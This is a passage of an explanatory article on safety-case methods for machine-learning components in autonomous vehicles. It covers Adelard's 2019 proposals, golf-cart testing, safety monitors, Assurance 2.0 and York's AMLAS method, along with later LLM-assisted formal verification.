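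Even so, the exercise showed that an ordinary industrial tool can find faults in machine-learning software without any new theory. Fixing them would support a claim that the program runs as written, but not a claim that the network recognises pedestrians.

### The claim about Python

Much machine-learning software is written in Python, which Polyspace did not cover in this study. In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that "no static analysis techniques or tools exist" for Python code. As worded, this was false, because programmers already used linters, which flag suspicious code, and type checkers such as mypy, which look for operations on the wrong kind of data. In 2018, researchers at ETH Zurich had also presented Nagini, a tool for proving properties of Python programs.

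Bloomfield and colleagues softened the claim in the 2020 notes, writing that no such methods existed "beyond simple linter analyses". They cited mypy and discussed attempts to formalise parts of Python, but they lacked a tool that could rule out whole classes of fault in the language as machine-learning developers write it.

They gave good reasons why such a tool is hard to build. A Python variable can hold a number and later hold text, so an analyser may be unable to determine what an operation will do before the program runs. Programmers can add type hints, but Python does not enforce them, and the authors doubted that machine-learning developers would restrict themselves to a strictly typed part of the language. They advised companies to consider rewriting safety-critical Python in a language that engineers can verify.

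They were less careful when they wrote that Python prevents overflow errors, which occur when a number becomes too large for its storage. Python's ordinary whole numbers do not overflow, but its decimal numbers and the fixed-size integers in common numerical libraries can.

AI has since made the existing tools easier to use. Willison (2025) points to a JetBrains Research study in which the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave promising results in three verification languages, including Nagini. But Nagini still needs type annotations and a written specification, which ordinary machine-learning code rarely has.

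### Cheaper proofs for supporting software

Verification of compiled code changed much more in 2026. Formal verification had always needed years of expert work, but language models can now write the proofs. Their tendency to make things up does little harm because a small, trusted program checks every step. As Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

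Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, demonstrated this on a large scale in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Together with the verification company Theorem, it used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines.

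The team turned existing fuzz tests into statements to prove. A fuzz test tries many inputs and reports any that crash the program, whereas the new proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years.

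This goes well beyond what the authors could do with YOLO in 2019, because static analysis tools can miss faults. But the proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V processor, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries. The same kind of proof would miss some of the faults that most worried the authors. A conflict over a webcam image arises only when several operations run at once, and a program that loads wrong but plausible weights may still exit normally.

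*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) extends the range of these methods with a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86 processors. Most personal computers use these processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifying what to prove and modelling the system. They work for a verification company and so have an interest in saying this, but the Adelard authors met the same problem in 2019. It is harder to specify that a network detects every pedestrian than that a program does not crash.

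### Testing the golf cart

Where proof was not feasible, Bloomfield and colleagues used tests. The golf cart combined YOLO with a stereo camera and LIDAR to choose its speed according to what was ahead. The team wanted to learn how well existing test methods worked on such a system and how simulation differed from reality. They based some tests on the cart's design and others on the failures and misuse they had identified in their safety analysis.

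They used a simulator called ViViD, which supplied artificial sensor data for a drive along a typical road. They also used a test room where the real cart ran on rollers in front of printed panels of people and cars. The room was small, so the team scaled down the distances and speeds.

The simulator's LIDAR was so slow that the team used only the part of the view within 15 degrees of straight ahead. Even on a powerful computer, the simulator took about a minute to process 57 seconds of driving, and the delay built up over a run. The timing also varied between runs, so the team could not repeat a test exactly. This makes software updates harder to check, because if the cart brakes later than before, the cause may be either the new software or the simulator's timing.

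In the test room, the cart reached its maximum speed and held it when nothing was in the way. But it detected the printed car so rarely that the vehicle tests were almost impossible. YOLO often labelled the whole panel a "bed", probably because the car was surrounded by blank white space and YOLO had been trained on pictures with different surroundings. It also labelled some of the laboratory equipment a "fridge". The team suggested printing the car on a picture of a road, or ignoring the "bed" label and using YOLO's next-ranked label, which was often "car". Ignoring the label would help in this room, but it would not make the network less sensitive to unfamiliar backgrounds.

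Other faults affected the braking. The cart sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close. After a single brake command, it had to stop completely before it could accelerate again, so one bad measurement could halt it unnecessarily. The team proposed that the cart brake only after several brake signals in a row, though this would also delay a genuine emergency stop.

The LIDAR was supposed to act as a safety monitor by covering the camera's blind spot, but it sometimes missed obstacles there or misjudged their distance. The team moved the obstacle to where the LIDAR could detect it, but the cart still stopped much later than the recorded data showed it should have. They had not yet found out why.

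The poor detection of cars, the forced stops and the blind-spot failures appeared only in the test room. The simulator tests had focused on the control algorithm, but these faults came from off-the-shelf equipment that did not behave as the team had assumed. A simulator built on the same wrong assumptions would not reveal the faults. However, the shorter distances in the room made the sensor readings vary widely, so some of the faults found there might not occur on a road.

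Early tests of one experimental vehicle can show that a particular fault is possible, but not how often it would occur in traffic. A single spurious stop was enough to expose a gap in the cart's specification. However, Bloomfield and colleagues give no failure rates, and flat panels in a small room are a poor sample of real roads. The results also do not show how well a newer image recogniser would perform. Many of the problems were unrelated to machine learning and undermined confidence in the test equipment, so the authors could not be sure of even a successful result. They recommended that developers justify, as part of the safety case, their trust in a simulator and any changes they make to a vehicle to test it.

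## How the proposals were developed and received, 2020 to 2026

The 2019 article left two large gaps. Its outline case relied on extra layers of protection around a machine-learning component without showing that they could work, and the article gave reviewers no way to tell a strong safety case from a weak one. Over the next few years, its authors worked on safety monitors to address the first gap and Assurance 2.0 to address the second.

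### Safety monitors

A safety monitor is a simpler component that watches a complex one and takes over when the system nears an unsafe state. Aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations already use them. In the 2020 notes, Bloomfield and colleagues adapted a design from a standard for unmanned aircraft, in which the monitor tracks both the vehicle and its surroundings and can hand control to a recovery function. The safety case then needs strong evidence about the monitor and the recovery function, but weaker evidence about the neural network is enough.

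The notes set two conditions for this to work. First, the designers must find a safe and useful region of operation that they can describe in terms easier to assure than the network itself. Second, the system must be able to detect that it is leaving this region and act on it. A monitor that reacts too late is useless, but the notes do not specify how quickly the system must respond.

A hypothetical shuttle bus travels at 5 metres per second. Its safe region could be all states in which the clear road ahead is longer than the bus's stopping distance. This region is easy to describe because the monitor needs only a speed and a distance and does not have to recognise the obstacle. If the brakes act after half a second and then slow the bus by 4 metres per second every second, the bus travels 2.5 metres before braking and 3.1 metres while braking, or 5.6 metres in total. A monitor that takes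 another half second to process its readings adds 2.5 metres, so it must intervene when the obstacle is at least 8.1 metres away. The designers could choose 30 metres to be safe, but then the bus would keep stopping in ordinary traffic.

The golf cart's unreliable LIDAR had already shown how the detection condition can fail.

What the recovery function should do depends on the application. A vehicle that loses one sensor might slow down and rely on the others. If every sensor fails, the notes suggest an "eyes closed" strategy, such as slowing down and stopping, though the authors had warned that stopping in the middle of a junction could be dangerous.

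### The templates for Britain's defence laboratory

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) developed the monitor further in a report for Dstl, the British government's defence science laboratory. All four 2019 authors took part, along with Luke Hinde. The report offers templates for five parts of a safety case: requirements, hazard analysis, the safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes to the system. The team meant the templates to support an engineer's own thinking rather than to be filled in like forms.

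The monitor template divides the monitor into guards and adds the time limit that the notes had left out:

| Guard | What it watches | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Conditions around the system | A light sensor that detects when it is too dark to fly a drone | Subtle departures from the training data are hard to measure |
| Health | The state of the machine-learning model | A check on whether small changes to an image alter the answer | Engineers must turn the resulting score into a claim about safety |
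| Behaviour | The system's inputs and outputs | A lower speed limit in bad weather | Normal behaviour may be hard to define |

Some guards need a measure of how far to trust each of the network's answers. One method trains the network to give a confidence value *c*, between 0 and 1, along with its prediction *P*. During training, the program scores *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T* instead of *P*, where *T* is the correct answer. If *T* is 1 and the network predicts 0.4 with a confidence of 0.5, the program scores it as if it had predicted 0.7. Low confidence therefore reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, and a separate penalty prevents the network from giving low confidence every time. Because *c* is not a probability, engineers have to test which value should trigger the guard, and test again whenever the model changes.

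Another method, attribution-based confidence, randomly alters the features that most influenced a model's answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. If the model gives its original answer for 83 of 100 altered images, the confidence is 0.83. But the answer may also be stable for an image quite unlike the training data, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise using this method only alongside other guards.

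In their example, they kept machine learning out of the guards, because a guard needs more assurance than the sensor it monitors and machine learning could make the guard impossible to verify. This rule is sensible for guards that check speed or light levels, but it is much harder to follow when a guard must detect that a network has missed a pedestrian.

The report describes other limits. A tiny change in the input can cause a large, wrong change in the network's output, but the monitor does nothing if the outputs before and after the change both lie inside the permitted region. An oversensitive guard can create danger by intervening when it should not. The sensor and the guard may also fail together, for instance because they use the same data stream.

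Joint failures also limit what engineers can gain by combining sensors. If five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority vote detects 99.1%. But if all five learned from the same incomplete data, they may all miss the same unusual object, and the vote won't help. The authors therefore ask for evidence of how independent the failures are. Some extra protection was clearly necessary at the time, since one claim they considered plausible for 2021 technology was that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second.

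The authors still listed the overall feasibility of justifying a monitor as a key challenge. They had broken the open question of 2019 into specific claims that a developer could try to support, but had not shown that anyone could support them all for a real vehicle.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out to make weak reasoning easier to find. In many safety cases, the subclaims strongly suggest the claim above them but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a step inductive and want engineers to replace it wherever possible with a deductive step, in which the claim must be true if the subclaims are.

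Suppose engineers show that the shuttle bus's guard works in sunshine, rain and fog, and conclude that it works in all the weather the bus will meet. That step is inductive, because it might snow. They can make it deductive by adding a side claim that the bus will run only in those three conditions. The side claim needs its own evidence, such as an operating rule that keeps the bus in its depot when snow is forecast. While a design is incomplete, Bloomfield and Rushby would let engineers insert a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", which stays in the diagram as a reminder.

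Deductive steps move uncertainty into claims that a reviewer can see and question, but they do not remove it. The side claim that engineers have found every hazard on an open road remains as doubtful as before.

Assurance 2.0 also requires engineers to search for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim or an argument step. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not justify the claim, for example that the engineers tested the guard with an older version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recorded run in which the guard failed to act. The engineers must show that the doubt is unfounded, or change the system or its safety case. They may stop when they know of no credible doubt that would change the conclusion and have examined and accepted the small doubts that remain.

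Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the claim is false, to offset the builders' bias towards confirming evidence. The countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For the Dstl templates, Adelard held two workshops where defence staff and outside experts looked for defeaters. The list includes tests that do not cover the whole safe region and guards that take too long to finish their checks.

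### Measuring evidence

Evidence can fit a claim perfectly and still be worthless, because it would have looked the same if the claim were false. To guard against this, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking in terms of a measure that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim published in 1952:

(P(*E* | *C*) − P(*E* | not *C*)) / (P(*E* | *C*) + P(*E* | not *C*))

Here P(*E* | *C*) is the probability of seeing the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true, and P(*E* | not *C*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result lies between −1 and 1, and is positive if the evidence supports the claim, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it counts against the claim.

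Suppose the claim is that a guard is reliable and the evidence is that it passed a simulated test course. If a reliable guard would pass with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.3, the measure is

(0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5

On an easier course, an unreliable guard might pass with probability 0.8, and the measure would fall to 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06. A reviewer can therefore expose a company that has run an easy simulation by asking how a bad system would have done on the same test.

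The figure of 0.5 is not the probability that the guard is reliable, because that probability also depends on what was known before the test. An engineer who put the probability at 50% before the test should now raise it to 75%, and one who put it at 10% should raise it to 25%.

In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby advise against calculating the measure. They prefer rough judgements such as low, medium and high, and think the main benefit comes from having to consider the opposite of the claim. This caution is wise, because an engineer can't estimate how often an unreliable guard would pass without some idea of all the ways it could be unreliable.

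They also explain how confidence in the parts of a case affects confidence in the whole. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, the engineer can multiply the confidence in each to get the confidence in the top claim. Twenty claims held with 95% confidence each give only 36%, and twenty at 99% give 82%, so a long safety case needs very strong evidence throughout.

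Bloomfield and colleagues reported that by early 2020 Adelard had trained 50 engineers in these ideas and had 200 more on a waiting list. Bloomfield and Rushby report "some success" in training and research projects. They give good reasons to expect the method to improve safety decisions, but they did not compare cases built this way with ordinary ones, and their paper includes no measurement of any improvement.

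### The 2024 report on AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, apply the same thinking to AI in general. In their June 2025 revision, they conclude that engineers cannot currently assure an AI component by showing that it contains few or no faults. Doing so requires a thorough understanding of how the component works, but a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training and its inner workings are opaque. They therefore want designers to trust such components as little as possible and surround them with guards and other layers of protection.

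They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, whose supporters try to assure the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. But they accept that both are necessary, because a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, which is difficult without machine learning. They therefore envisage guards that use some AI and are themselves guarded by simpler or different systems, until the last layer consists of conventional components. This relaxes the rule in the Dstl example, where no guard used machine learning.

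The report also extends the calculations about test driving. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. If examining its design and construction has also made them 95% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10*n* more hours without failure. In that case, 10,000 hours of testing could support 100,000 hours of operation in the first year, and a first year without failure could support the next. This only works if conditions stay much the same and the earlier confidence was justified. Engineers may be able to reach that confidence for a conventional guard, but by the report's own reasoning they cannot yet reach it for a neural network.

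General-purpose AI is harder to guard, because a guard needs a clear definition of an error. For these systems, Bloomfield and Rushby put more emphasis on resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering from them. They recognise that this does not address irreversible harm, although the same techniques might provide early warning. They also suggest new guidewords for hazard studies, so that engineers would ask what happens if an output "is a lie" or "is offensive", as well as if it is late or missing. Their research agenda includes the assurance of AI-based perception, a problem that the available verification methods could not solve in 2019.

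### Citations and influence

The article itself has had a modest reception. Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, counted 20 works citing it in January 2026. Its authors have tended to cite their other work. Neither the Assurance 2.0 paper nor the Dstl report lists the article among its references, and the Dstl report cites the 2020 project notes instead.

Other researchers, such as Burr and Leslie (2021), had their own starting points. Their *Ethical Assurance* extends argument-based assurance from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability. They say that research on applying the method to machine learning is limited but growing, and their three examples of notable work all have authors from the University of York.

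Nobody appears to have published a direct critique of the article. The closest is *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which criticises the later templates by Bloomfield and colleagues for giving no guidance on linking a safety case to the process of developing a machine-learning model. This is a little harsh, because the Dstl report covers training data and the training process. But it mostly sets out what a developer should argue, with less on what to do at each stage.

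The 2019 article has a documented but indirect link to safety cases for AI systems, through Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work by Barrett and colleagues that applied Assurance 2.0 to an AI safety case. This does not show that the 2019 article influenced the safety cases that AI companies now write for their most advanced models.

### The York approach

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, published in *Computer* in April 2024, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues seem to take the opposite view. They write that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", though engineers must supplement them. All ten authors worked at York, including Philippa Ryan Conmy, who had moved there from Adelard. The article has 31 references but does not cite the 2019 paper, so it is not a reply to it.

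Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "disruptive" in the earlier title. Bloomfield and his colleagues wanted to keep safety cases and adapt them, which is also what York proposes. Paterson and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the 2024 article, say for their part that established methods for assuring conventional software do not apply to machine-learning components. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme funded both TIGARS and the York work.

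There is a real difference in where they put their effort. Adelard's authors looked for ways to rely less on the machine-learning component, while York produced a detailed method for assuring the component itself. This method, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the hazards it could contribute to.
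2. Turn the system's safety requirements into specific requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Show that the trained model meets its requirements.
5. Test it on data that the developers did not use to build it.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once installed in the system.

Each stage produces evidence for a ready-made argument pattern, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector that has to run on a small computer in a car. The developers must store the model's numbers less precisely to make it fit. This may reduce its accuracy, so they repeat the safety tests on the car's hardware.

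The difference is one of degree, because York also expects developers to monitor the component in use and provide a fallback. McDermid and colleagues place AMLAS inside a wider method for the whole vehicle or robot, which covers what happens when the vehicle or robot leaves its intended conditions. They also admit that their approach does not specify precisely how much evidence a safety case needs. The 2019 article does not specify this either.

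York's method, AMLAS, has had more users than the 2019 article's proposals have had citations in the works discussed here. Researchers have applied AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. A team that included none of its developers used it for an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians. According to Paterson and colleagues, it has also supported guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry. These uses show that developers can follow the method, but they do not yet show that it prevents accidents.

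AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models from its main scope. Habli and other York researchers, again including Ryan Conmy, addressed general-purpose AI in 2025 with the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument. It places evidence about a model inside a safety case for the whole system and its social setting, and emphasises hazards that arise from a model's new capabilities.
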